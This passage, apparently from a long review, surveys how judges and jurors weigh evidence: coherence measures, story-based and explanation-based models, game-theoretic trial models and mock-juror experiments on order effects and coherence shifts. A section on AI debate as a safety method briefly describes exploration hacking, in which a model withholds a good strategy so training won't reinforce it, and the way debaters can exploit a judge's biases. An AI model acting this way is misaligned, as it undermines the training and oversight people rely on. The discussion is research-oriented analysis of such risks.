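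A measure of coherence depends only on the claims, not on how reliable the witnesses are. Olsson proves that if a measure gives different scores to different cases of full agreement, then for some value of *r* the claim with the higher score will be the less probable one. One measure avoids this by giving every case of full agreement a score of 1. It divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is. Two witnesses who both say "Steve did it" therefore score the same as two who both say "Steve, Martin or David did it", so the measure can't help us choose between such cases.

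Olsson doubts that Thagard's network approach avoids the problem, because its structure is close to that of the probabilistic models. Thagard himself thought it unclear how to measure the coherence of a single hypothesis, because that coherence depends on its competitors. In the small network for the Johnson case, for example, the revenge hypothesis lost activation when its rival improved.

Bovens and Hartmann reply by giving up the idea that any two sets can be ranked by coherence. A list of symptoms that all point to one disease is plainly more coherent than a list of symptoms that rarely occur together, but other pairs of sets may not be comparable. In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2004), they construct a partial ranking that preserves the link between coherence and confidence. Olsson objects that their example doesn't require a partial ranking, because a measure could treat the difficult cases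 as ties. Schupbach (2007), in *On the alleged impossibility of Bayesian Coherentism*, argues that the impossibility result depends on which other things are held equal, and that other reasonable choices avoid it. Roche, in *On the truth-conduciveness of coherence*, defends the more modest claim that coherence implies some increase in the probability of truth.

Hartmann has since become more optimistic about coherence. In *Why Coherence Matters*, Hartmann and Trpin (2023) propose a measure that they find tracks truth better than other measures, and they think coherence is probably our best available guide when more direct evidence is missing. The impossibility proofs rule out only a guarantee that a more coherent account is more likely to be true, so coherence can still be a good guide overall even if it sometimes fails.

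Shogenji's *Why does coherence appear truth-conducive?* contains a more awkward result for defenders of coherence. In a simple model of independent evidence, the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence depends only on its prior probability and its relation to each piece of evidence. Shogenji concludes that coherence between the pieces plays no independent role. In the example of the man at the scene, we multiplied the odds by three for each witness without asking how coherent the reports were. On this view, coherence looks like a guide to truth because independent evidence for a true hypothesis tends to be coherent.

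### Comparing explanations of the same evidence

Jurors only have to choose between a few accounts of the same evidence, not rank every possible set of claims. The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo base their theory of legal proof, usually called relative plausibility, on this choice. As *Narrative, Truth, and Trial* (Griffin, 2013) describes it, fact-finders ask which account, if true, would best explain the evidence as a whole, rather than whether each element of the case reaches a certain probability. An explanation is better if it is consistent and simple, explains more facts and more kinds of facts, agrees with background beliefs, and needs fewer assumptions made just to save it.

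Griffin applies the theory to the death of Julie Jensen in Wisconsin in 1998. Ten days before she died, she gave a neighbour a sealed letter for the police that named her husband Mark as the first suspect if anything happened to her. Tests later showed that she had swallowed ethylene glycol, a poison found in antifreeze. Someone had used the couple's computer to look up methods of poisoning, and Mark was having an affair. He claimed that Julie, who was being treated for depression, had killed herself and framed him in revenge. A Bayesian juror would ask how much the letter raised the probability of murder. A juror following Allen and Pardo would ask whether murder or suicide better explains the letter, the searches, the poison and the other evidence together.

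These approaches are less far apart than they sound. A calculation with two imaginary stories shows what a good comparison has to take into account:

| | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Probability of the evidence if the story is true | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Before the evidence is considered, story A is six times as probable as story B. But the evidence is eight times as probable if B is true as it is if A is true, so the odds then favor B by 4 to 3. A juror who chose the story that best matched how things usually happen would choose A and be wrong more often than not.

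Coverage, the story model's other main criterion, connects a story to the evidence and can correct this mistake, but only if jurors treat it as a matter of degree. Both stories allow for the evidence, so a juror who checks only whether a story can account for it will see no difference between probabilities of 0.1 and 0.8. Griffin quotes the legal scholar Richard Friedman, who thinks that after assembling the stories, jurors do consider which one was more likely to produce the evidence, and by how much.

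An advocate for story A might try to improve its coverage by adding a detail, such as that a key witness is lying. Suppose the evidence is 80% likely if A is true and the witness is lying, but the witness has only a 10% chance of lying if A is true. The product is now 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.024, which is lower than before. By the conjunction rule, no added detail can raise it above 0.03. A juror who notices that the story now explains more, but not that the extra assumption makes it less probable, will be misled. This is why Allen and Pardo's condition about saving assumptions matters.

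The obvious objection to relative plausibility is that the best explanation available may still be a poor one. Stories A and B have a combined prior probability of only 0.35. If the evidence is 10% likely on all the remaining possibilities, they add 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.065 to the total probability of the evidence, bringing it to 0.135. The probability of story B is then 0.04 / 0.135, or about 30%, so B is probably false even though it is the best single story. Even if A and B were the only possibilities, B would have a probability of just 57%, far too low for a criminal conviction.

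For criminal trials, Pardo proposes a stricter comparison. The prosecution proves a fact beyond reasonable doubt if some plausible explanation of the evidence includes it and no plausible explanation leaves it out. Jensen's lawyers asked the judge for a similar instruction, which would have required jurors faced with two reasonable interpretations to adopt the innocent one. The judge gave an instruction to similar effect in different words. Pardo's standard prevents a weak explanation from winning just because its rivals are weaker, provided that jurors can think of explanations neither side has offered. Jurors must still decide what counts as plausible, and they can do so only from their own ideas of what usually happens.

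### Anchoring a story in general rules

The Dutch psychologists Willem Wagenaar, Peter van Koppen and Hans Crombag addressed that weakness in *Anchored Narratives* (1993). They agreed that judges and jurors think in stories, but argued that a good story proves nothing until evidence connects it to general rules that are safe to believe. They called these connections anchors. For example, a neighbour's testimony that X left the house that evening supports the story that X is guilty only if people can usually recognise their neighbours and usually tell the truth about what they saw.

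Most such rules have exceptions. If it was dark, or the neighbour had a grudge against X, the fact-finder needs a further story about the lighting or the grudge, with anchors of its own. This continues until it reaches rules that nobody in the case has reason to dispute. In the story model, a juror can accept a weak item of evidence because it fits well with everything else, but in anchored narratives a good fit does not make up for a missing anchor.

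Rules that everyone accepts may still be false. Griffin gives two examples: the belief that people never forget a face, which persists despite growing evidence that mistaken identifications lead to wrongful convictions, and the belief that sexual offenders reoffend at a high rate, which statistics do not support. A story anchored in either rule would seem secure. Wagenaar and colleagues can reply that stating a rule openly at least allows a lawyer or an expert witness to challenge it, whereas an ordinary story leaves it unstated. But they give no exact standard for how safe a rule must be, and small risks add up. A story that depends on five separate rules, each right 90% of the time, has the same problem as the story with five uncertain elements.

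### Griffin's case against relying on stories

Griffin accepts that jurors organise evidence into stories. But she worries that they bring expectations from fiction to the trial, which can distort the facts in close cases, especially where the verdict depends on what someone was thinking.

In fiction, every detail matters. Griffin cites the lawyer Alan Dershowitz, who recalled a trial in which a businessman had insured the life of a partner who was murdered soon afterwards. In a thriller, the policy would mean that the businessman was the killer, but real business partners often insure each other, so the policy is only slightly more likely if he is guilty than if he is innocent.

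Readers also expect a complete account, and jurors fill in whatever the trial leaves out. Leslie McGee, a teenager, confessed to shooting a Chicago taxi driver. At her trial, neither side mentioned that she had previously had a sexual relationship with him. The defence thought it would weaken the argument that she had not planned the killing, and the prosecution did not want to contradict her confession. The jury therefore chose between two stories that both left out an important fact. Comparing explanations cannot correct for such an omission, because the explanations only have to cover the evidence presented.

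Finally, stories end with a resolution, and Griffin suggests that the wish for one led juries to convict carers of shaking babies to death on questionable evidence. This example is less convincing, because many medical experts at the time testified that bleeding around the brain was a sign of recent shaking, and only later recognised other causes. A jury that trusted them would have gone wrong even if it had calculated probabilities perfectly.

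Griffin also thinks a powerful story may have overridden doubts in the Jensen case. A jury convicted Mark Jensen in 2008. One juror said the jury had not felt able to act as psychologists and decide whether his wife, Julie, was suicidal, and another called her letter a "clear road map". Courts later overturned the conviction because the jury should not have seen the letter, but in 2023 a second jury convicted him without it. The letter may therefore have mattered less than the first jurors thought. The second verdict does not settle whether the story was true, since the other evidence fits the same familiar plot of the unfaithful husband.

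Griffin reports a counterargument from Dan Simon, who sees reason to believe that truthful evidence is more likely than untruthful evidence to make a good narrative. This is plausible because real events have causes and leave consistent traces, which a liar has to invent and make fit together. Coherence is therefore some evidence of truth, but how much depends on how easily a skilled advocate can make a false account equally coherent. Griffin does not want to remove stories from trials and considers it impossible, and she grants that weighing them carefully may reveal as much as it distorts.

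She argues instead that trials already combine stories with other ways of finding out what happened. Opening statements are mostly storytelling, while cross-examination and closing argument are more analytical. Jurors also assemble stories and then test them, although she cites psychological research suggesting that quick, intuitive judgements often override slower reasoning when the two conflict. Deliberation can help because jurors have to give each other reasons for what they may first have believed on instinct. They may also fill the same gap in a story differently, because their experiences differ, and so discover that the evidence did not fill it.

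## Theory of when rival advocates lead a judge to the truth

A skilled advocate can make a false account coherent, but an opponent who knows the same facts may be able to stop it from winning. Economists study when this happens by treating a trial as a game in which each side chooses what to reveal and the judge draws conclusions from those choices. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found that competition between partisans brings out all the relevant information only under certain conditions, and that a sophisticated, well-informed judge may not need competition.

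The partisans in their model have information that the judge can verify. They can keep a document back, but they cannot forge one.

### How a sceptical judge reads silence

Suppose a buyer sues the seller of a used van. Before the sale, a garage gave the seller a certificate listing between zero and three faults, with each number equally likely. The judge will award damages in proportion to the number of faults. For now, the buyer has no evidence and only the seller can show the certificate.

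If every seller stayed silent, the judge would expect 1.5 faults on average. A seller with no faults or one fault therefore does better by showing the certificate. But once those sellers show theirs, silence would mean two or three faults, an average of 2.5, so a seller with two faults will also show it. Only sellers with three faults then stay silent, so the judge can treat silence as an admission of three. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom showed in 1981 that a single partisan will reveal everything in this way if every possible state of affairs can be proved, as D'Agostino and Seidmann (2017) recount in *The First and Last Word in Debates*.

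The judge must know that the certificate exists, that the seller has it and what the seller wants. Suppose instead that half of all sellers have lost their certificates, regardless of how many faults their vans have. A judge who reasons correctly will then expect a silent seller's van to have about 1.8 faults. Sellers whose vans have two or three faults can stay silent, as if they had lost their certificates, and pay too little. A seller with a perfect van and no certificate pays for about 1.8 faults that the van does not have.

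Giving the buyer a copy of every surviving certificate solves most of this problem. The seller shows the certificate if it lists no faults or one fault, and the buyer shows it if it lists two or three. If neither shows it, the certificate has been lost.

### Two parties and three documents

Opposed interests can help even a naive judge, who assumes that the documents presented are the only ones that exist. Suppose the van's brakes failed, and the seller is liable only if they believed at the time of sale that the brakes were faulty. Up to three documents exist: a warning from the garage about the brakes, a later invoice for repairing them, and a still later letter telling the seller that the repair had failed.

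| Documents that exist | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| None | Not liable |
| Warning | Liable |
| Warning and invoice | Not liable |
| Warning, invoice and letter | Liable |

Both parties have copies of whatever exists. If all three documents exist, the buyer can produce all three, and the seller has nothing to add. If only the warning and the invoice exist, the seller can produce both. Whichever side deserves to win can ensure that it does by producing every document that exists, so the naive judge always reaches the correct verdict. Milgrom and Roberts found that sufficiently opposed interests can, in this way, reduce or even eliminate a judge's need for prior knowledge and strategic sophistication.

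Without the buyer, the seller wins every time by showing the naive judge nothing. A sceptical judge also has trouble, because a seller with only the warning and the invoice cannot prove that there was no letter. The judge must either assume the worst and rule against innocent sellers, or let sellers win by hiding the letter. An informed opponent solves this problem, because a buyer who had the letter would have produced it.

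Now suppose the buyer is present but never received a copy of the letter. The seller can show the warning and the invoice and win a case they should lose. In many courts, discovery rules reduce this danger by requiring the parties to disclose evidence to each other before trial. D’Agostino and Seidmann show that when the two sides hold different evidence, there may be no equilibrium in which the judge learns what evidence each side has. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own.)

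Finally, suppose that anyone can forge documents at no cost. The buyer will always produce a letter, and the seller will always produce proof of a successful repair. The judge sees the same papers whatever happened, so learns nothing from them.

In most real disputes, advocates can lie, but lying takes effort and puts their reputation at risk. *Competition in Costly Talk* (Vaccari, 2021) models two fully informed advisers with opposed interests, who face a larger penalty the further their reports are from the truth. Each adviser reports a number, and the decision maker prefers one option if the true number is positive and the other if it is negative. In the equilibria that Vaccari considers sensible, each adviser sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates, so the decision maker learns only part of what the advisers know and sometimes chooses wrongly.

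If the two advisers are evenly matched, the decision maker does best to follow whichever makes the more extreme report, because the adviser favoured by the truth can make an extreme report with a smaller lie. If the truth is +2, claiming +5 requires a lie of 3, while claiming −5 requires a lie of 7. The rule would be useless if large lies were no harder to tell than small ones.

Vaccari's advisers report privately. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) also assumes that lies are costly, and compares ways of consulting advisers. It finds that consulting opposed advisers publicly, one after the other, is the only arrangement that is efficient, minimal and robust to collusion between them.

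Important facts can go unmentioned even when documents are perfect. In the van case, a document that changes the verdict always helps one side, so that side produces it. But at Leslie McGee's trial, neither side brought up her relationship with the taxi driver, because each expected it to damage its own story.

### When the facts are only partly provable

An innocent defendant often cannot prove their innocence. *The Order of Presentation in Trials* (D'Agostino and Seidmann, 2021) studies trials in which witnesses cannot lie and both sides can call all of them, but the testimony may not settle whether the defendant is guilty. In these trials, it can matter which side goes first. If the litigants could always directly prove guilt or innocence, the order would not matter and there would be no wrongful verdicts.

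Their main example has three innocent states of the world and one guilty one. We can add probabilities that meet their conditions:

| State | Available witnesses | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent, first version | First | 2% |
| Innocent, second version | First and second | 30% |
| Innocent, third version | Second | 30% |
| Guilty | First, second and third | 38% |

The third witness proves guilt. Jurors do not know which witnesses are available, and they convict if they think guilt is more than 90% likely.

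Suppose the defence goes first, and a guilty defendant calls only the first witness. An innocent defendant in the first version has no other witness to call, so the jury cannot tell the two apart. The probability of guilt is 38 / (38 + 2), or 95%, and the jury convicts both. The guilty defendant cannot do better by also calling the second witness, because the prosecution would reply with the third. If the defendant does not call the second witness, the prosecution has no reason to call the third, since it is already winning.

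This is an equilibrium in which the jurors convict an innocent person in 2% of trials, even though no witness lies, both sides have all the evidence and the jurors reason perfectly. The same game has another equilibrium in which every verdict is correct, and the theory does not predict which one the players will reach.

The wrongful conviction disappears if the prosecution goes first. If the prosecution called only the first witness against a guilty defendant, the defence would reply with the second, and the jury would see the same evidence as when an innocent defendant has both witnesses. The jury would acquit, because the probability of guilt would be only 38 / (38 + 30), or about 56%. The prosecution therefore has to call the third witness whenever it can, and the first witness alone becomes a sign of innocence. D'Agostino and Seidmann conclude that litigants who share their evidence may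 prefer to go second but never to go first, so the common-law order, with the prosecution first, can benefit the defendant.

Their model leaves out speeches, so lawyers influence the jury only by choosing which witnesses to call. Jurors understand exactly what each witness's evidence rules out, and no lawyer can persuade them that the third witness's evidence fits an innocent story. The van case has the same limitation, because its documents have a fixed meaning. These models can therefore explain how competition brings out evidence, but not whether jurors will interpret it correctly.

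### Partisans or a neutral investigator

A legal system could avoid partisans by having the judge investigate. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compares this inquisitorial procedure with an adversarial one, in which the parties make their cases to an arbitrator. Shin finds the adversarial procedure strictly better, even if an investigating arbitrator would be as well informed, on average, as the two parties, because it lets the arbitrator place the burden of proof on the right party.

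As a simplified example, suppose a disputed fact is equally likely to favour A or B. If it favours A, A can prove it 90% of the time, but if it favours B, B can prove it only 30% of the time. Neither will reveal a fact that helps the other.

When nobody offers proof, the fact probably favours B, because A would usually have had proof if the fact favoured A. The arbitrator therefore puts the burden of proof on A, and is wrong only when the fact favours A and A cannot prove it, which happens in 5% of cases. An arbitrator who investigates alone and finds the proof 60% of the time, the average of A's and B's rates, has to guess in the other 40% of cases. Half of those guesses are wrong, so the error rate is 20%.

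An arbitrator in an adversarial system needs to know which party is more likely to have proof. Putting the burden of proof on B by mistake would raise the error rate to 35%, far higher than if the arbitrator investigated alone.

Other models are less favourable to rival advocates. In Kobayashi and Froeb's (2000) *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, the adversarial court compares the most favourable piece of evidence from each side, while the inquisitorial court averages all the evidence it collects. The parties are better informed but the investigator is neutral, and neither system is always better. *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) finds that adversarial trials achieve a given level of justice at lower social cost. But what each party can spend on investigation depends on personal wealth,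 and a poor defendant may have the incentive to investigate without the money to do it, so the inquisitorial system may still be preferable.

### Why honest argument might win an AI debate

Debates about QuALITY stories nearly meet the conditions under which a naive judge can succeed, because the opposing debaters both have all the evidence and cannot forge quotes. But strict length limits prevent the side with the better case from presenting all of it.

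The economists Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein studied such a limit in 2001. In their model, as D'Agostino and Seidmann describe it, a question has five aspects, each favouring one side, and two opposing speakers can each prove only one aspect that favours their own side. A listener who commits in advance to a decision rule does better with these two speakers than with a single speaker who proves two aspects. The listener also does better if the opponents speak in turn, because the second speaker's choice can then depend on the first's.

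Many of the questions researchers want to use AI debate for have no hidden text to quote. The debaters can claim anything, and the judge can check only small claims. Bart Lipman and Duane Seppi analysed a similar situation in 1995. According to D'Agostino and Seidmann, Lipman and Seppi showed that the listener can learn the truth in equilibrium if the speakers can disprove any false claim about it. AI debate depends on the similar assumption that refuting a lie is easier than telling one successfully.

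Suppose a debater's answer rests on ten claims, each of those rests on ten more, and so on for six levels. The full argument contains a million basic claims, far too many for a judge to check. But if the answer is false and the reasoning is valid, at least one of the first ten claims must be false. The opponent picks that claim, then a false claim beneath it, and so on until they reach a basic claim that the judge can check. If the answer and all its supporting claims are true, the opponent has no false claim to pick. The best strategy is therefore to argue honestly, because a perfect opponent can beat a liar but not an honest debater.

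UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, compares debate to a game of Go, in which one sequence of moves is evidence of who is the better player even though the players never explore the other sequences. If debaters have unlimited computing power, play optimally and can cross-examine each other, debate can provably settle any question in NEXP, a class of problems for which even checking a proposed solution may take exponentially long. The judge needs only polynomial time, which grows far more slowly as problems get larger.

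Actual debaters have limited computing power. In the example, an honest debater may know that the answer is false without knowing which of the million basic claims is wrong. If only one is wrong and the debater guesses at each level, the chance of reaching it is one in a million. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, meaning one whose flaw is computationally intractable for both debaters to find. The liar doesn't need to know where the flaw is either. We therefore can't infer much from optimal play about how often honesty wins between particular language models, or about the dishonest tactics that have worked for human debaters.

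### Doubts from public argument and markets

*Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate*, an online essay based on a conversation with the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, questions whether honesty wins even in the limit of skill. In public argument, simple and attractive falsehoods often beat complicated truths. *Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate* uses the minimum wage as its example: the case for it takes a few sentences, while a convincing case against it might take a slim economics textbook, every page of which gives an opponent something to attack. (Whether the short argument is actually wrong is disputed among economists.)

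A commenter replied that long arguments deserve more suspicion, because each uncertain step makes them less likely to be sound. This is correct when the steps are uncertain, but a true explanation may be long only because the listener lacks the background, and a judge who penalises length will then mark it down even though each step is nearly certain. AI debate also lets the opponents concentrate on one disputed step, unlike public argument, and the essay acknowledges that this might help.

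The essay's comparison with markets is harder to answer. Suppose people consistently expect three times as much enjoyment from a lollipop as they get. Competition will still push its price down to the cost of making it, but people will buy too many lollipops. Similarly, competition between skilled debaters produces the arguments that most persuade the judge. If the judge has a bias that favours a false argument over the correct reply, better debaters will exploit it more reliably. The essay presents only a few minutes' thought and does not show how common such biases are. But the problem is real, because the argument for honesty assumes that the judge assesses the final claim correctly.

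### What UK AISI's safety case requires

In 2025, UK AISI published a sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. The system in the sketch is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, trained through debate. The argument needs four claims to hold:

- Training has brought the debaters close to the game's global equilibrium, where both play nearly the best strategies available.
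- In any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in no more than a small fraction of cases.
- Continued training keeps the error rate this low while the system is in use.
- Errors at this rate cannot cause unacceptable harm, because it would take many bad actions to do serious damage.

The first claim concerns the difference between optimal and actual play. Training can settle on a strategy that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. A model might also deliberately avoid a successful strategy so that training will not reinforce it, for example by never using a good counterargument in order to keep people from learning about it. This is called exploration hacking, and UK AISI does not yet know how to rule it out reliably.

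The second claim requires the debate to give nearly the same answer as an infeasible process that explores every argument and counterargument. Obfuscated arguments would make the two answers diverge. UK AISI proposes to avoid them with prover-estimator debate, in which one model divides its case into subclaims and the other assigns each a probability. This works only if small changes in those probabilities do not change the answer. If they would, the protocol returns no answer, which is safe but not useful.

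Even the complete process could be wrong. People learn some truths from long experience and cannot easily set them out as a chain of reasoning. A debater might also use the same word in different senses in different subclaims, so that each subclaim looks true but the whole argument is false. Human judges' random mistakes should average out during training, but their systematic mistakes will not. One possible remedy is to let debaters block claims on which people are likely to be biased. UK AISI expects good human input to be among the hardest requirements to meet, and does not think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument of this kind.

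## Experiments with mock jurors

The economic models of trials do not specify how jurors interpret the evidence. Psychologists study this with mock jurors. The most informative experiments present the same evidence in different forms to randomly assigned groups. If the groups' conviction rates differ by more than chance can explain, the form of the evidence must be the cause.

### Different verdicts, different stories

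In their 1986 study, Pennington and Hastie interviewed people from jury pools who had watched the filmed Johnson trial and chosen a verdict. Jurors who chose different verdicts had different stories in mind, but their understanding of the verdict categories and their use of the standard of proof did not vary with the verdict. Jurors disagreed mainly about what had happened, not about the law. Hastie adds that their accounts were narratives rather than, say, lists of arguments for and against.

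The jurors told their stories only after choosing a verdict, so the interviews cannot show that the stories caused the verdicts, or that jurors would have organized the evidence as stories without the interviewer's questions. Pennington and Hastie acknowledge both problems in their chapter of *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, 1993).

Their next study, published in 1988, dealt with the second problem. According to the psychology blog OnFiction, participants read 119 statements from the Johnson case, gave a verdict and then took a surprise memory test. Those who had voted guilty recognised more statements from the prosecution's story than those who had voted not guilty. They also falsely recognised more statements that followed from that story but had never appeared. Those who had voted not guilty made the corresponding mistakes for the defence. Participants had apparently built a story without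 being asked for one, but they could have reached the verdict first and then built the story to justify it.

### The same evidence in a different order

To find out whether stories affect verdicts, researchers have to make one story easier to build and see whether more people vote for it. In *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, Pennington and Hastie (1987) describe such an experiment, which they published in full the following year. They had 130 college students listen to a tape of 100 sentences summarising the Johnson trial, 50 for each side, and choose between murder and not guilty. The prosecution's sentences always came first. Each side's sentences were either in story order, which followed the original events, or in witness order, which followed the witnesses' testimony at the trial.

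| Students who voted guilty | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

The gap of 47 percentage points between 78% and 31% comes from changing the order in which both sides presented their evidence, but each side controls only its own order. Switching from witness order to story order gained the prosecution 15 points if the defence used witness order and 28 points if the defence used story order. The same switch gained the defence 32 points if the prosecution used witness order and 19 points if the prosecution used story order. If the groups were about equal in size, each had some 32 students, so every percentage in the table has a margin of error of around 15 points. The overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, but the sizes of the separate gains are uncertain.

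When both sides used the same order, the conviction rate was similar whichever order they used (59% or 63%). Story order gave one side an advantage only if the other side did not use it. This gives some reason to hope that equally skilled opponents will cancel out each other's rhetoric, but it does not show that a conviction rate of about 60% was right.

The students' confidence is harder to explain. Whichever verdict they chose, those who heard both sides in story order were more confident than the others. Pennington and Hastie had not predicted this, though they took it as further evidence that the strength of the rival story matters. But if confidence depends on uniqueness, two well-told stories should leave a juror less sure. Perhaps evidence that is easy to follow makes people more confident in whatever they conclude from it. *Evidence coverage and argument skills* studied people on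 jury duty who justified their verdicts in two abridged trials. It found that the most certain people did not use the most evidence, which also fits poorly with the model's account of confidence.

No one knows which verdict in the Johnson experiment was true, but the split between the groups still implies that many students were wrong, in the sense that their verdict did not match what really happened. If Johnson was guilty of murder, 22% of the students in one of the two extreme groups were wrong and 69% in the other, an average of about 46%. If he was not, the figures are 78% and 31%, an average of about 55%. Either way, these students did about as well as a coin toss. This is weak evidence about jurors in general, because an effect of presentation is easiest to detect in a case on which people already disagree. We also can't tell whether story order led students towards the truth or away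 from it without knowing which side was telling the truth.

Hastie also reports previously unpublished results on what lawyers can gain from stories. When the opening statement gave mock jurors the prosecution's story, 75% convicted, compared with 40% when it gave them the defence's story. In another experiment, 48–54% convicted after hearing a weak defence story and 42–45% after hearing none. Hastie writes that a weak story is worse than no story, but concedes in a footnote that the difference was not statistically reliable, so the data show only that the weak story did not help.

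Pennington and Hastie tested the effect of presentation again in *Explaining the Evidence* (1992). *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (Qiao and Lagnado, 2025) reports that the 1992 study presented the evidence either as a story or by issue, which breaks up the causal sequence. The arrangement affected both the verdicts and the influence of evidence about credibility. Participants remembered the evidence equally well either way, so better recall does not explain the story's advantage. A juror who doubts the source of a story has a good reason to reject it, but how much that doubt affects the verdict seems to depend partly on how well the rest of the evidence is organised.

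### Coherence shifts

The story can also change how jurors see the evidence. In a coherence shift, a person's ratings of items of evidence change to agree with the verdict they are leaning towards. Unlike confirmation bias, this does not require an initial opinion. A slight lean towards one side makes that side's evidence look better, which strengthens the lean.

*It Must Have Been Him* (Carbone, 2015) describes the standard method, which Dan Simon, Keith Holyoak and colleagues developed. Participants first rate the strength of evidence in short, unrelated scenarios. They then play a young judge in a trial that contains the same kinds of evidence, and are told to wait for a veteran judge's opinion before deciding. While they wait, they say which way they lean and rate the evidence again. Finally, they learn that the opinion is not coming, give a verdict and rate the evidence a third time.

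At the start, the ratings were largely unrelated: someone who trusted the eyewitness was no more likely to trust the fingerprint match. By the end, those who convicted rated most of the incriminating evidence strong and most of the exonerating evidence weak, and those who acquitted did the reverse. About half convicted and half acquitted, yet nearly everyone chose the highest or second-highest level of confidence.

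Carbone is too strict in thinking that the rating of an item should not change much when it appears in a trial. If a suspect's fingerprints are on the weapon, an eyewitness who named that suspect is more likely to be right, so a sensible juror will trust the eyewitness more. But good reasoning cannot explain why two groups with the same evidence became almost certain of opposite conclusions. In a real case, about half of these very confident people would have been wrong.

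Carbone improved the method by randomising the order of the evidence and which side each item favoured. The 306 mock jurors in his first study still showed clear coherence shifts and were not aware of them. Their provisional leanings affected how they rated later ambiguous evidence, and their pretrial attitudes to prosecution and defence predicted the direction and size of the shifts. Carbone asked some participants to justify their decisions and others to play devil's advocate as they considered each item, but neither remedy reduced the shifts. This suggests that telling a judge to consider the other side is not enough to reduce them, though a real opponent may do better than an imaginary one.

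Carbone found no such shifts in a second study, of public defenders, but that study concerned plea bargaining and did not directly compare them with the mock jurors. In a third study, the shifts among jurors who acquitted seemed smaller when they heard the defence's case straight after the prosecution's rather than after a delay, but the evidence for this was weak (*p* = 0.09).

A warning may not prevent these distortions either. Newswise reported on experiments in which Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo first showed participants a 20-minute video that warned prospective jurors in Wisconsin against hasty conclusions. After each item of evidence, participants marked which party it favoured and which verdict they were leaning towards. Among the student participants, 75% distorted the evidence to some degree in favour of whichever verdict was ahead. The results from 148 people in a Wisconsin jury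 pool also supported the hypothesis that people distort evidence in this way.

*Defendant Should Have the Last Word* (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, 2017) reports two experiments in Germany with a version of Simon and colleagues' case. In one of the opening scenarios, an eyewitness is 99% sure which person brought flowers for a colleague. Later, the evidence against a man accused of theft includes an eyewitness identification. On a scale from −5 to 5, ratings moved towards the participant's verdict by an average of 0.42 points in the first experiment and 0.57 in the second. These shifts are reliable but small, though they could matter in a close case because they affect many items at once in the same direction.

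Under the doctrine of harmless error, an appeals court can uphold a conviction despite a mistake at the trial, such as admitting evidence that the jury should not have heard, if the mistake probably did not affect the outcome. Carbone points out that if coherence shifts occur, the improperly admitted evidence may have changed how jurors saw the other evidence. The court therefore may not be able to judge the mistake's effect just by asking whether the other evidence is strong enough.

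### Who speaks last

Countries differ on which side has the last word. In US federal criminal trials, the prosecution argues, the defence replies and the prosecution rebuts. German law gives the last word to the defendant. In D'Agostino and Seidmann's model, the order matters because it changes which witnesses the two sides call. Psychologists ask whether the order would matter even if the evidence were the same. It would not matter to a Bayesian juror, who multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence and gets the same answer in any order. An order effect is called a primacy effect if the earlier evidence has more influence, and a recency effect if the later evidence does.

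In the case Engel and colleagues used, a company accuses an employee, Hans, of stealing money from its safe. Few people knew the access code, an eyewitness reported seeing Hans there, and someone saw a car of the same uncommon type as his. But another person saw Hans shortly afterwards at a place that would have been hard to reach in that time. Participants saw each of the twelve pieces of information only once.

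In the first experiment, 221 people received either the incriminating evidence first or a balanced mixture. Those who saw the exonerating evidence last gave a lower probability of guilt. They also convicted less often, but that difference was not statistically significant. The second experiment, with 332 people, added a group who saw the exonerating evidence first. Some participants in each group also had to say halfway through which verdict they were leaning towards. The researchers' statistical model gives these figures for them:

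| Order of the evidence | Leaning towards guilty halfway | Final estimate of the probability of guilt | Voted guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating first | 61% | 53% | 33% |
| Balanced | 27% | 60% | 45% |
| Exonerating first | 12% | 64% | 58% |

The group most inclined to convict halfway through was the least likely to convict at the end. Whatever came last had more influence than what came before. Engel and colleagues conclude that courts need not worry about judges forming provisional views, because people correct for them. They also warn against reading too much into the results, since some of the effects on verdicts were weak.

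Engel and colleagues used a version of the case in which, according to an earlier calculation, the probability of guilt is over 99.9%. By that standard, the main mistake was to acquit Hans, and hearing the exonerating evidence last made this mistake more common. The standard is debatable, because participants may have had reasons not to take the figures in the case at face value. Still, the result shows that giving the defendant the last word does not necessarily make verdicts more accurate. Engel and colleagues defend the German rule on the ground that false convictions are worse than false acquittals, an argument that does not depend on the rule reducing the total number of mistakes.

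Earlier experiments had produced both primacy and recency effects. In *Witnesses and Their Testimony* (1982), D. C. Pennington (not Nancy Pennington) criticised previous studies for not simulating courtroom procedure properly. In his own experiment, which kept the structure of a criminal trial, he found a primacy effect, with mock jurors convicting most often when the strongest prosecution witnesses and testimony came first. But in 2005, Kristi Costabile and Stanley Klein found that incriminating evidence had more influence if it came late in the trial. In a 1990 experiment by Saul Kassin and colleagues, a lawyer's explanation of an ambiguous piece of evidence had more influence on people who enjoy hard thinking if it came before the evidence, and on others if it came after.

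Professional experience may not do much to reduce order effects. Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025), in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, gave summaries of six real Polish criminal cases to 40 judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 people without legal training. Each summary had an incriminating part and an exonerating part. Participants showed a clear recency effect overall, and it did not differ significantly between the professions. With so few prosecutors and attorneys, the experiment could easily have missed such a difference, so it does not show that lawyers and laypeople are equally susceptible. The researchers did not preregister their analysis, and participants read the summaries at home, where nobody could check that they followed the instructions. However, a follow-up experiment in a laboratory found the same order effect.

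### Deciding along the way or at the end

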